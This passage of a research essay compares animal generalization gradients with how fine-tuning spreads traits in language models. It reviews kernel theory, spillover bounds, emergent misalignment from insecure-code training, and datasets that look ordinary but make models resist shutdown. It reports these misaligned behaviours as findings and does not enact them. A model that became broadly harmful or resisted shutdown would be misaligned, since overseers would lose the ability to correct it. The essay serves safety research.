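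This is good evidence that the model's gradients reflect the framing, but weaker evidence that the two pulls are opposed. Giordani subtracted the mean gradient before computing the cosines. If two examples had gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1), their cosine would be 0.98, and a step on either example would help with the other. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), would leave (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. If Giordani's mean covered both datasets, the subtraction alone could have made similar gradients look opposed. The comparison also used only the weights of the final attention projection, a small part of the network.

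### The rule for a language model

A language model outputs many probabilities rather than a single number. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, extended the one-step analysis to this case. When the model trains on prompt *x* with the desired token *y*, the log-probabilities for another prompt *x*′ change by

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') = -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x')\,\mathcal{K}(x',x)\,\mathcal{G}(x,y) + O(\eta^2).$$

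𝒢 is the error on the training example. For the usual loss, it is the model's current probabilities minus a list with 1 for the desired token and 0 for the rest. 𝒦 is the tangent kernel, which is now a matrix because raising the score of one token for *x* may affect the score of any token for *x*′. 𝒜 subtracts the average score change, weighted by the current probabilities, from each token's score change, so that the probabilities for *x*′ still add up to one.

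Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "Ja", "Yes" and "Hm". For the training prompt, the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and the desired answer is "Ja", so 𝒢 is (−0.9, 0.7, 0.2). For simplicity, assume that the kernel doesn't mix the tokens and that the kernel times the learning rate scales each entry by one tenth. The update subtracts the result, so the push on *x*′ is (0.09, −0.07, −0.02).

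If the model's probabilities for *x*′ are 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, the weighted average of the push is −0.06. Subtracting it gives changes in log-probability of about +0.15 for "Ja", −0.01 for "Yes" and +0.04 for "Hm". "Hm" gains even though the push on it was negative, because the far more probable "Yes" was pushed down more. If "Ja" had started with a probability of 0.95, the same push would have raised its log-probability by less than 0.01. Two prompts with the same kernel value can therefore show quite different changes, depending on the probabilities the model already gave each answer.

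Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), illustrates the rule with a network that reads handwritten digits. One training step on an image of a 4 also raised the probability of the answer "4" for an image of a 9, but had almost no effect for a 0, which looks less like a 4. Over a longer run the kernel changed considerably, but after roughly the first 30 passes through the data, the ranking of how strongly digits influenced one another stayed fairly stable. The thesis relies on this ranking rather than on a constant kernel. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland found that relative influence was roughly stable in language-model fine-tuning too.

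A stable ranking would be enough to predict which prompts an update affects most, but not how many of the answers to those prompts will show the trait.

In the thesis, Ren also reports a kind of spillover that distance from a single example could not explain. During fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs, the model grew steadily more likely to answer question A with the training answer to question B, a combination it never saw in training. Rephrasings of A's correct answer became more likely at first, then less likely. Ren attributes the difference to the fact that training on either pair makes the mismatched answer more likely, while only training on the pair for A does the same for a rephrasing. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may be one reason fine-tuning can make some kinds of hallucination worse.

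For answers longer than one token, the calculation has to add up the influences of all the training tokens and soon becomes unwieldy. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the decomposition to models that refuse harmless requests, considers only the first token of the answer and approximates the kernel to save memory. The first token may be enough for refusals, which often begin in recognizable ways, but it would be a poor guide to insecure code, where the vulnerability may come many lines in.

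### When an update has to spill over

*Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses the same parameter gradients to prove that, under certain conditions, fine-tuning must change a model's outputs on other inputs. It defines spillover loss as half the average squared change in output over a population of those inputs. This loss includes every change, good or bad, so it is broader than a measure of how far a particular trait spreads.

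Their explanation rests on the fine-tuning tangent space, which contains every direction that can be made by combining the parameter gradients of the training examples. Small steps of gradient descent stay almost entirely within it. Tangent-space overlap, γ, describes how much movement in this space affects the other population. To find it, take a step of length 1 in each direction in the space, compute the average squared change in the population's outputs, and keep the smallest result. That is γ². If **r** lists the initial errors on the training examples, the theorem says that

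$$\text{Spillover loss} \ge c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\lVert \mathbf{r}\rVert}{\sigma}\right)^2,$$

where σ is the most that a unit step can change the training outputs and *c* is a constant. (The published bound also contains a factor for the scale of the outputs, set to 1 here.)

In a linear model, the weights have to move at least ‖**r**‖/σ to remove errors of size ‖**r**‖. Gradient descent moves them inside the tangent space, where each unit of movement changes the other population's outputs by at least γ (root mean square). Most of the proof for other models shows that curvature does not cancel this effect.

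In the two-weight example, training on *a* allows movement only along the first weight. If the other population is half *b* and half *c*, a unit step changes the output by 0.8 on *b* and 0 on *c*, so γ² is the average of 0.64 and 0, or 0.32. Adding *c* to the training set allows movement in every direction in the plane, and γ², the smallest average squared change over those directions, falls to 0.2. Adding training examples can lower γ but never raise it, because the minimum is taken over more directions. Awasthi and colleagues acknowledge that the bound weakens as the training set grows. With thousands of examples, it may guarantee almost no spillover, even if the actual spillover is large.

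The theorem also assumes squared loss, far fewer training outputs than weights, and a "lazy" regime in which the weights move so little that the parameter gradients hardly change. Because the theorem gives only a lower limit, a small γ does not show that an update is safe.

Awasthi and colleagues built a linear model, a two-layer network, and a network with one attention layer followed by a small multilayer network. They pretrained each on 5,000 artificial inputs from two populations, A and B. Then they changed the target outputs of 8 to 100 inputs from A, fine-tuned each model on those inputs, and measured how much its outputs for B changed.

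In one series, each population lay close to a six-dimensional subspace, and the researchers varied how many of the six directions the two populations shared. With 32 fine-tuning examples, spillover in the linear model rose from 0.0026 when the populations shared no directions to 0.1555 when they shared all six. In the attention model it rose from 0.0062 to 0.1493. Spillover also followed the tangent-space overlap, which the researchers computed from the pretrained model before any fine-tuning, so this measure avoids the circularity of Rustom and colleagues' search. But sharing more directions also makes the inputs more alike, so a simple cosine between inputs might have predicted the same trend.

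Awasthi and colleagues also tried a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the new weights and the pretrained ones. In the attention model, it greatly reduced how far the weights moved, but spillover was still large when overlap was large. The one-step rule suggests that this is because the penalty shortens the step without turning it away from *b*. Halving a step along (1, 0) halves the change for both *a* and *b*, so *b* still changes by 0.8 times as much as *a*. The penalty can therefore remove the spillover only by preventing the model from learning the example.

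They did not test any of this on language models, and say that explaining emergent misalignment this way would need a more detailed study of real fine-tuning. Related evidence comes from model editing, where researchers change individual facts in a language model. *O-Edit* (2024) reports that in long sequences of unconstrained edits, the updates overlapped considerably in direction, which could let later edits disturb earlier ones. It concludes that keeping the total weight change small is necessary but not sufficient, and that the edits must also point in directions that interfere little with one another. This supports the claim about direction in actual language models, but only for protecting facts, not for preventing a trait from spreading.

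### Intensity

Awasthi and colleagues ran a second series to test whether spillover simply depends on closeness to the training data. Here A and B had the same mean, but B's inputs were more spread out, with a variance that reached more than 60 times A's. As B's variance increased, a typical B input lay farther from the training examples and its output changed more.

In a linear model, the output is the sum of each input number times its weight. The parameter gradient is therefore the input itself, so doubling an input must double the change in its output. The experiment rules out straight-line distance as a general predictor, but it does not show that the outputs for larger inputs changed by a larger percentage. At least in the linear model, those outputs were larger to begin with, so the percentage change would be about the same.

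This resembles animals' gradients on intensity dimensions, which often keep rising beyond S+, as Ghirlanda described in 2002. *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat* combined results from several experiments for the rats that preferred longer panels, plotting responses against the ratio of test length to training length. The results were very similar wherever the ratios matched. For these rats, at least, the ratio seems to be a better scale than the difference in centimetres.

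The one-step rule offers a common explanation. If a stimulus more intense than S+ activates the same units more strongly, its parameter gradient points in the same direction but is longer, so training on S+ changes the response to that stimulus more than the response to S+ itself. We should therefore expect a generalization gradient centred on S+ only when the stimuli have parameter gradients of equal length. Equal lengths are plausible for rearrangement dimensions such as wavelength.

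People's responses along an intensity dimension also depend on what they have learned is safe. In *Role of Cue Training, Context, and Stimulus Intensity on Fear Generalization*, participants learned that one of 11 intensities predicted an unpleasant outcome. When the weakest intensity was the safe cue, they expected the outcome most at the strongest intensity, well beyond the one that had predicted it. When the strongest was the safe cue, expectation peaked at the intensity that had predicted the outcome, with no significant shift. A general tendency to respond more to stronger stimuli cannot fully explain these results, since learning that the strongest intensity was safe overrode it.

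*Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* points out that a curve that rises across the whole test range could still peak and fall beyond it. The linear model has no such peak, because its response keeps growing with the input. An animal's response must stop growing at some point, if only because its receptors reach a maximum.

Intensity has a less clear counterpart in a language model. A token can't be made more intense, because tokens come from a fixed list. Most current language models also rescale their activations before each layer, which removes much of the effect of an activation's overall size. Writing "URGENT" ten times may strengthen some internal feature, but it also changes the text, and other features change with it. We could still measure, before fine-tuning, whether such prompts have longer parameter gradients. Representation distance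 would not detect this because it uses cosines, which ignore length. Suppose harmful answers became more common as requests grew more urgent than those in the training data. The kernel could explain that trend only if gradient length or direction had predicted it.

### Whether fine-tuning is close enough to linear

The one-step rule is accurate for a small enough step, but fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and the kernel may change during training. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions under which the initial kernel is enough. The output changes almost linearly with the weights, and the parameter gradients stay approximately what they were before training.

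They tested 14 language tasks on RoBERTa-base, an older model that fills in missing words and has about 125 million weights, using 16 or 64 examples per category. Eight tasks met both conditions consistently. But the criterion was lenient, because the linear version of the model needed only half the improvement that real fine-tuning achieved.

How well the kernel worked depended on whether the prompt made the task resemble what the model already did. On TREC, where the task is to classify questions by type, the prompt was just a colon. With 16 examples per category, a predictor built from the kernel classified 56% of questions correctly, compared with 80% for ordinary fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues' explanation is that a model that can already nearly do a task has to change only slightly. By that reasoning, the kernel should be least reliable for fine-tuning that teaches behaviour the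 model would otherwise strongly avoid.

The choice of optimizer matters too. Most fine-tuning uses Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Early in training, Adam acts roughly as if it moved every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Malladi and colleagues therefore derived a different kernel for it:

$$K_{\text{sign}}(x',x) = \nabla_\theta f(x')\cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\theta f(x)\big).$$

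If we train on *b*, whose gradient is (0.8, 0.6), a plain gradient step changes *c* 60% as much as *b*. The sign-based step goes in the direction (1, 1), which changes *b* by 1.4 units and *c* by 1, or 71% as much. Two developers with the same model and data could thus get different spillover because they used different optimizers, and no distance that depends only on the prompts can predict that difference.

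LoRA should make less difference. Malladi and colleagues proved that, for plain gradient steps, LoRA approximately preserves the kernel if its rank is large enough and full fine-tuning already satisfies the two conditions. The proof gives little reason to expect this at rank 1.

The penalty that failed to prevent spillover might still make it easier to predict. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how far a fine-tuned model can depart from its linear approximation when training penalizes movement away from the pretrained weights. Its main tests also used RoBERTa-base, with LoRA. On a sentiment task, the strongest penalty reduced the movement of the weights from 2.52 to 0.29 and the gap between the real and linear models from 2.79 to 1.71, but it lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 89.3%. Milder penalties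 widened the gap, to as much as 3.40, so the penalty does not dependably keep the model close to its linear approximation.

The kernel can at least be quick to compute. For Rahimi Afzal and colleagues' largest dataset, a kernel on 32 examples took about four minutes, compared with almost 13 hours for the fine-tuning. Speed matters because a developer has no use for a forecast that takes longer than fine-tuning the model and looking at the result. However, the calculation covered only about 37,000 trainable weights and would need far more computation for a large model.

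Both studies compared the real and linear models on the task used for fine-tuning, but spillover happens on other prompts, where the linear approximation could be better or worse. The studies also used small models. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, one of the models that became misaligned after training on insecure code, has about 250 times as many weights as RoBERTa-base. Theory suggests that wider networks can be closer to linear, under conditions that a particular fine-tuning run may not meet.

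Experience may also change which stimuli are similar for an animal. *Olfactory experience shapes the evaluation of odour similarity in ants* first measured how ants generalized after learning a single odour, and fitted a bell curve to the results. It then tried to explain their behaviour after discrimination training by combining that curve with an inhibitory one centred on the unrewarded odour. The combination explained only part of the behaviour and left large errors. Discrimination training may have changed the similarities themselves, as a changing kernel would, or the chosen curves may have had the wrong shape.

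The insecure-code experiments may show such a change. With a fixed kernel, answer probabilities on a distant prompt should begin to change as soon as those on the training prompts do. Yet in Betley and colleagues' step-by-step test, misalignment appeared only after the model's coding had begun to change. The kernel may have changed around then, or the delay may come from measuring misalignment by counting sampled answers. A few hundred samples would almost certainly miss a harmful answer whose probability had risen 100-fold, from one in a million to one in ten thousand. Recording the kernel and the log-probabilities of the same harmful answers at every step would show which explanation is right.

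## How spillover falls with distance in fine-tuned language models

The closest thing so far to a measured generalization gradient in a language model comes from Li and colleagues, who used representation distance.

### Harmful answers against distance

Li and colleagues used six open models with 14 to 32 billion weights and four training sets: insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips about extreme sports. They did not train every model on every set, so there were 12 pairs of model and dataset.

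The eight questions from the original insecure-code experiment are too few to trace a curve. Li and colleagues therefore sampled 2,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a collection of requests that people typed to language models. Many such prompts can't be answered harmfully, so the team instructed a smaller model to be evil, had it answer all 2,000, and kept the 822 prompts whose answers a judge model rated above 50 for evilness on a scale from 0 to 100.

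Before fine-tuning, they ran each model on the prompts it would be trained on, recorded the activations at each prompt's last token, and averaged them to get the centre of the training data. They then measured each test prompt's distance from this centre. After fine-tuning, each model answered every test prompt once, and the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored the answers.

Harmfulness fell with distance in all 12 pairs. The rank correlation between the two averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 without fine-tuning. Two further models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, showed the same trend. It was weaker in GPT-OSS-120B after training on insecure code, perhaps because that model gave few harmful answers at any distance.

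This distance depends only on the prompts, so it cannot distinguish Betley and colleagues' insecure-code data from their secure-code control, which used the same prompts.

The result supports the claim that spillover falls with distance, but it doesn't test the shape of the curve. A rank correlation uses only the order of the scores, so it would be the same for Shepard's exponential, a Gaussian or a straight line. The scores are also averages of a judge's ratings, rather than counts like a pigeon's pecks, and nobody knows whether the step from 20 to 40 on the rating scale equals the step from 60 to 80. Counting how often each prompt gets a clearly harmful answer would avoid this problem. Li and colleagues couldn't do that because they had the model always choose its most probable next token, which gives one fixed answer per prompt. A prompt with a 40% chance of a harmful answer could therefore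 score zero.

### How strong the trend is for a single prompt

Because the −0.73 is a correlation between averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, the trend for single prompts must be weaker. We can estimate by how much. Let *S* be the variance in scores that distance accounts for and *N* the remaining variance. If the trend is roughly a straight line and the scatter is independent from prompt to prompt, then

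$$r_{\text{single}}^2 = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad r_{\text{group}}^2 = \frac{S}{S+N/20}.$$

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between group averages was −0.72. Putting this into the second formula makes *N* about 19 times *S*, and the first formula then gives a correlation of about −0.23 for single prompts. Distance would therefore account for roughly 5% of the variance between individual answers. A developer could use distance to decide which broad kinds of prompt to test first, but not to conclude that any particular prompt is safe.

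Choosing the best layer for each pair matters less, though it must have inflated the average somewhat. The 822 prompts make about 42 groups, and the rank correlation between two unrelated quantities across 42 points has a standard deviation of about 0.16, so even the best of 60 layers would rarely reach −0.5 by chance.

The judge, GPT-5.4, is another source of error. Li and colleagues scored 200 answers by hand, and the rank correlation between their scores and the judge's was 0.60. Two other judge models agreed with GPT-5.4 about equally well on 1,000 answers. Li and colleagues call this reliable, though the agreement is only moderate. Random errors would weaken the trend, so they can't explain it. A bias could, for instance if the judge scored advice more harshly than other kinds of answer, since three of the four datasets consist of advice. The judge's scores showed no trend in the untuned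 models, which is evidence against such a bias, but those models gave little bad advice for the judge to score harshly.

The trend also depends on measuring distance with the cosine. For the model Gemma-3-27B-IT trained on insecure code, straight-line distance gave the opposite result, with more harmful answers farther from the training data, so a forecast based on it would have had the wrong sign. At the layer measured, the activations all pointed in nearly the same direction but differed widely in length, so straight-line distance mostly measured length, and prompts with longer activations drew more harmful answers. Awasthi and colleagues' artificial inputs also changed more when they were larger. But Gemma's rescaling of its activations should cancel most of any effect of length, and Li and colleagues do not settle the cause.

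### Other explanations for the slope

Li and colleagues could rule out open-endedness as an explanation only for the insecure-code data. The other three datasets all contain requests for advice, which resemble open-ended prompts in general. A regression on distance and open-endedness would show how much each contributes, if the two are not too closely correlated.

If some prompts simply offer more opportunity for harm, a model that is harmful for any other reason should show the same slope. To check this more directly, Li and colleagues made untuned models harmful by instructing them to be evil or by showing them eight examples of evil answers. They used all 2,000 prompts for this comparison because they had selected the 822 with the help of an evil instruction. The table gives the rank correlation between harmfulness and distance from the insecure-code data.

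| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Instructed to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | −0.64 | −0.28 | 0.00 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

The averages are −0.75, −0.08 and +0.43. Li and colleagues conclude that only fine-tuning produces a clear decline with distance, and they argue that this counts against the view that fine-tuning gives the model a general evil persona. However, the models differ. In Olmo, the evil instruction produced as steep a decline as fine-tuning did, although it had nothing to do with code, so we can't tell whether that model's slope comes from the training data or from the prompts. The evidence that distance matters is much stronger for Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma.

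The eight evil answers are a less useful comparison because they responded to Betley and colleagues' open questions, but Li and colleagues measured distance from the insecure code. A prompt far from the code may well be close to those questions, which could explain the positive correlations. Measuring distance from the eight examples would show whether examples in a prompt produce their own generalization gradient.

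### Moving the training data

Guttman and Kalish varied both the training colour and the test colours, and the peak in responding moved with the training colour. An experimenter can do something similar with a language model by changing the training data and keeping the test questions fixed.

Li and colleagues rewrote three datasets in a different format, keeping the content roughly the same. They turned bad medical advice and a set of unpopular aesthetic preferences into code, and insecure code into advice. For example, one person's taste for out-of-tune recorder solos became a Python function that returns a sentence about it. They tested the models on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, which are conversational and so closer to the advice format than to code. Changing the format lowered misalignment by 52.5% on average, and they report that the advice format produced more misalignment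 than the code format.

That fits a gradient, but in some cases the rewriting changed more than the format. In one insecure-code example, the original answer only contains a faulty pattern for checking web addresses, while the advice version adds that fixing the pattern would be "unnecessary fussiness". Advice to leave a security hole is easier to recognize as bad than the hole itself, so it might spread further. The recorder example is cleaner because the sentence stays the same. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to have judges rate how openly harmful each version is, then compare versions with equal ratings.

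The datasets also changed the models' activations in different ways. Researchers can estimate the direction in which activations shift when a model's answers become misaligned. In Olmo, the directions from medical and financial training had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical and insecure-code training averaged −0.04. Removing the medically trained model's own direction from its activations lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from the same activations raised the rate to 15.3%. Researchers therefore can't simply reuse measurements from one harmful dataset to forecast the effects of another.

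### Rewording a prompt

If harmfulness depends smoothly on distance, a trivial change to a prompt should hardly affect the answer. Li and colleagues tested this by adding one or a few random tokens to the end of each of the eight questions. They made 200 versions and sampled 30 answers to each. The spread of average scores among versions of the same question was between 52 and 74 points, depending on the model.

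Some of this spread must be due to chance. Suppose answers to a question score 90 points in 30% of samples and zero otherwise. The average of 30 answers then has a standard deviation of about 7.5 points, and the highest and lowest of 200 such averages typically differ by about 40. If the reported spread is the gap between the highest and lowest versions, well over half of it could be noise.

The rest of the variation in harmfulness seems to be real, because it is partly predictable, but distance does not predict it. Across three models, the correlation between distance and harmfulness ranged from −0.12 to −0.06 for added tokens and from −0.23 to +0.07 for paraphrases of the questions. These are again correlations between group averages, so the correlation for individual versions must be even weaker.

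One reason is that a distance records how far a prompt lies from the centre but not on which side. Li and colleagues therefore looked for a direction **v** along which harmfulness rises, and scored each prompt by

$$(\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu}) \cdot \mathbf{v},$$

where **x** is the prompt's activation in the untuned model, here averaged over the tokens of the response, and **μ** is the centre of the training data. Suppose **v** is (1, 0) and two rewordings lie at (3, 4) and (−3, 4) from the centre. Both are at a straight-line distance of 5, but the first scores 3 and the second −3. This fitted direction had correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 with harmfulness for added tokens and 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases.

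However, Li and colleagues found **v** by regression on the fine-tuned model's own scores for the 822 prompts, so a developer would have to fine-tune and test the model before using **v**. It can help predict which rewordings of a question are risky in an existing model, but it can't predict the effects of a future update.

Distance thus seems to separate topics and kinds of request, while differences within a topic depend on something else. Animal gradients are most informative over small differences, such as 10 nanometres of wavelength. So far there is no evidence that representation distance works at such a fine scale.

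### Political views and implanted facts

Spillover also falls with distance when the trained trait is unrelated to harm. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes models fine-tuned on liberal or conservative conversations. The researchers asked the models direct political questions, then broader questions about worldview, and gave them a task that measures gender bias. The political shift shrank as the questions got further from the training topics, but it still affected the gender-bias task.

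Beliefs implanted as facts spread less than stated preferences. The researchers fine-tuned models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The training changed the sentiment of answers to directly related questions, but not answers to loosely related ones or behaviour on downstream tasks, where a model has to apply what it learned rather than talk about it. The researchers conclude that stated preferences carry over to actions more readily than implanted beliefs do.

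If they are right, the width of the gradient depends on what the examples teach, so no single curve can describe both kinds of training. But the two experiments differed in topic and format as well as in whether they taught preferences or facts. A fairer comparison would keep to one topic, such as factory farming. It would train one model on conversations with people who object to factory farming and another on documents that report the facts behind the objection, then test both on the same downstream task.

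### Surprise as a predictor

Distance does not measure how much an example has to change the model. Before training, the model may assign a high probability to what a text states, or a very low one. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, found that this probability predicts how far the text's effects spread.

Sun and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,320 short texts, ranging from plain facts to word salad. Each contained one of 12 keywords for colours, places, jobs or foods. They trained a model on one text at a time, by putting it in 20 to 40 consecutive batches of otherwise ordinary training data. One text contained the claim that joy is most often associated with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also sometimes used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

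They call this priming and measure it by how much more probable the keyword *k* becomes after test phrases *T* on the same theme, such as "The color of sand is":

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_{T}\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(k \mid T)}{P_{\text{before}}(k \mid T)}\right].$$

If training raises the probability of "vermilion" from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 for every phrase, the score is 100. Of eight measurements taken before training, the keyword's probability in its own text best predicted priming. Texts caused priming when that probability was below about one in 1,000, and very little when it was above. Sun and colleagues found this relation in the PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama model families. In PaLM-2, three presentations of a text were enough to produce it.

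Each keyword appeared in 110 different texts, and the relation also held among texts with the same keyword. A ratio can look large just because a word was rare to begin with, but these texts had the same test phrases and the same starting probabilities after them, so rarity could not have produced the trend.

Priming still weakened with distance, as a colour word was primed much less in answers about countries or jobs than in answers about other colours, though some priming remained. The comparison has only two levels of distance, same theme and different theme, so it gives the coarsest possible gradient. The one-step rule can include both predictors because it multiplies the error on the training example by the kernel between the two prompts.

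But the size of the error in a single step can't explain the threshold. The error on a keyword is one minus its probability, so it is 0.9 for a probability of one in ten and 0.99999 for one in 100,000. The difference in priming has to build up over many steps, because the model needs more training to learn an improbable word. To reach a probability of 99%, the word's log-odds must rise by about 16 from one in 100,000, but only by about 7 from one in ten. If other prompts received a fixed share of that rise, surprising texts would cause more priming.

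If this explanation is right, priming should increase as the model memorizes the text. Sun and colleagues looked for this pattern over the first five gradient steps and found it in PaLM-2 but not in Llama or Gemma. They say they do not yet understand the mechanism. They also note a parallel in mammals, where surprise triggers the storage of new memories in the hippocampus.

To test whether surprise causes the spread, they rewrote the 48 texts with the strongest priming to make the keyword less surprising. For example, a claim that ripe bananas are vermilion became a claim that they are "a bright red-orange color, more accurately described as vermilion". The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM-2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, while the models still learned the original text. Texts chosen for extreme scores tend to score lower when measured again, but that can't explain the whole drop,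 because simple rewordings and added consequences reduced priming less. Surprise is a plausible cause of the spread, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the rewrite also puts a new phrase directly before the keyword, and the model may have tied "vermilion" to that phrase instead of to colours in general.

Sun and colleagues also found a way to limit priming without changing the training text. After training, they undid the largest 8% of the weight changes and kept the rest. In PaLM-2, this lowered priming by a median of 96% and left memorization largely intact. If that also works for traits, the spread of an update depends partly on which weight changes a developer keeps, and no one could predict it from the prompts alone.

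### Forecasts that do not measure distance

The forecast that takes the least compute would be to put some training examples in the untuned model's prompt and check its answers. When Sun and colleagues put their texts in the prompt, the relation between keyword probability and priming was much weaker than after training, though it remained for a few keywords. The comparison is not exact, because their prompt introduced each text as a strange but true story, which ordinary training does not do. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that examples in a prompt can predict the effects of fine-tuning.

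Another option is to have a language model read the dataset and predict the result. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this with more than 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as sycophancy. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a model on a dataset would significantly increase one kind of failure. The score is the probability that a forecaster gives a higher forecast to a case where the failure increased than to a case where it did not, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast the effects of their own fine-tuning scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing.

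Chen and colleagues designed a system for this purpose that reached 0.801. One language model examines the dataset, and another rates how coherently the dataset pushes towards each failure. A regression then combines these ratings with how common the failure was in other training runs and how often the model being fine-tuned already showed it. The system's probabilities were also reasonable, with a mean squared error of 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for always predicting 22%, the share of test cases in which the failure increased.

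Among the ratings made by reading the data, the regression gives almost all the weight to the dataset's strongest push towards any failure, even when it is predicting a different failure. If spillover followed a gradient, we would expect the match between dataset and failure to matter more. But Chen and colleagues tested every failure with multiple-choice questions in the same format, which may have made all the failures about equally distant from the data. They also acknowledge that these questions are only a proxy for behaviour in open conversation. When they used the forecasts to remove risky training examples, misalignment on the multiple-choice questions usually fell, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

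A reader can often see what is wrong with these datasets. In *Mass Producing Training Data With Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find small datasets that look like ordinary training data to a reader but produce an unrelated behaviour in a model fine-tuned on them. They collected 6,575 such datasets for eight behaviours. One consists of everyday questions with no sign of distress, but a model fine-tuned on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

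They then showed 64 of these datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked which of the eight behaviours each would cause. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time, and a leading language model was right 86% of the time. But random guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets caused several behaviours and any of them counted as correct. About two thirds of the datasets made the model resist being shut down, so giving that answer every time would have scored slightly higher than the researchers did. When only the behaviour that the search had aimed for counted, the researchers scored 21% and the language model 57%, against 12.5% for guessing.

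The search favoured datasets whose effects language models fail to predict, so accuracy on ordinary data may be higher. Some datasets also did not produce their effect again when Ye and colleagues repeated the training, which limits how accurate any forecaster could be. Still, 72% of the datasets produced their effect in all five other models tested, which suggests that most of the effects depend more on the data than on the peculiarities of one model.

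A generalization gradient would help little with such data, because the training answers about everyday matters show no distress. We could measure how far a critical remark lies from the training prompts, but we couldn't predict from that distance that the model would apologize.

Comparing a model's internal features before and after fine-tuning can find side effects without anyone reading the data. In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran both versions of a model on the same general text and looked for features that had become stronger or weaker. They report up to 95% accuracy at identifying which subjects a model got worse at after researchers removed its knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry. For emergent misalignment, they report 50% accuracy in one place and 68.2% in another. The second figure appears with perfect precision and 68.2% recall, which is arithmetically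 possible only if every category in the test was affected, so the method could not have raised a false alarm. The method also needs the fine-tuned model, so it cannot predict spillover before fine-tuning.

The most accurate prediction made before training concerns facts. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took facts that models had already learned, such as which continent a place is on, and gave each answer an arbitrary label. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned a model on examples such as Paris paired with "crab", without explaining the rule, then tested whether it would also label Munich "crab".

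Before fine-tuning, they trained a simple linear classifier to predict the continent from the model's activations for each place name. They repeated this for 70 relations in 11 models. Within each model, the classifier's accuracy on a relation correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with how well the new labels generalized. How well the model could state the original facts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. After they controlled for the model's ability to state the facts, the number of answers and training examples, and how often the names occur in ordinary text, the classifier's correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82.

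A model may thus be able to output that Munich is in Europe without that fact affecting how it learns something new about Paris. This resembles Lashley and Wade's argument that a difference guides generalization only if it is already a dimension for the learner. It may also explain why a single overall distance predicts spillover unevenly. Two cities can differ in most respects and still share the one property that matters for the new label. A classifier can pick out that property, while a cosine over all the activations mixes it with the others.

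Mehri and Schütze used test prompts that closely resembled the training prompts and scored only which of the permitted labels the model preferred, so they did not study spillover itself. To apply their method to a harmful trait, a researcher would first have to guess which property of a prompt the trait will follow, such as whether it asks for advice, and then check whether a linear classifier can read that property from the untuned model. Guessing would be the harder step because most of the insecure-code prompts share several properties.

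## How discrimination training narrows the spread

A developer who can't guess which property of the prompts a trait will follow can try to control this by adding training examples. For instance, to keep the trait within Python requests, the developer could add other requests with answers that don't show the trait. Animal experimenters do something similar when they add an S−, a stimulus in whose presence responses go unrewarded. Some choices of S− limit the spread of responding much more than others.

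### Jenkins and Harrison's tones

In 1960, Jenkins and Harrison trained pigeons to peck for food in the presence of a 1,000 Hz tone. According to the University of Louisiana textbook chapter *Attention & Categorization*, one group heard the tone whenever a light was on and food was available. When tested with tones from 300 to 3,500 Hz, these birds pecked about equally at all of them. Birds that got food during the tone but not during silence showed a peaked response curve, and the curve was much narrower in birds that got food at 1,000 Hz but not at 950 Hz.

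The flat curve matches Lashley and Wade's prediction for an animal that has never had to compare pitches. But Guttman and Kalish's pigeons, which also trained without an S−, showed steep curves for colour. Early experience doesn't seem to explain the difference, because most birds raised in light of a single colour still showed peaked curves. Kerr, Ostapoff and Rubel found flat curves for pitch in birds raised with a single sound. Colour and pitch may differ because a pigeon looks at the disc it pecks, so it can hardly miss the colour, but it can ignore a tone that fills the chamber.

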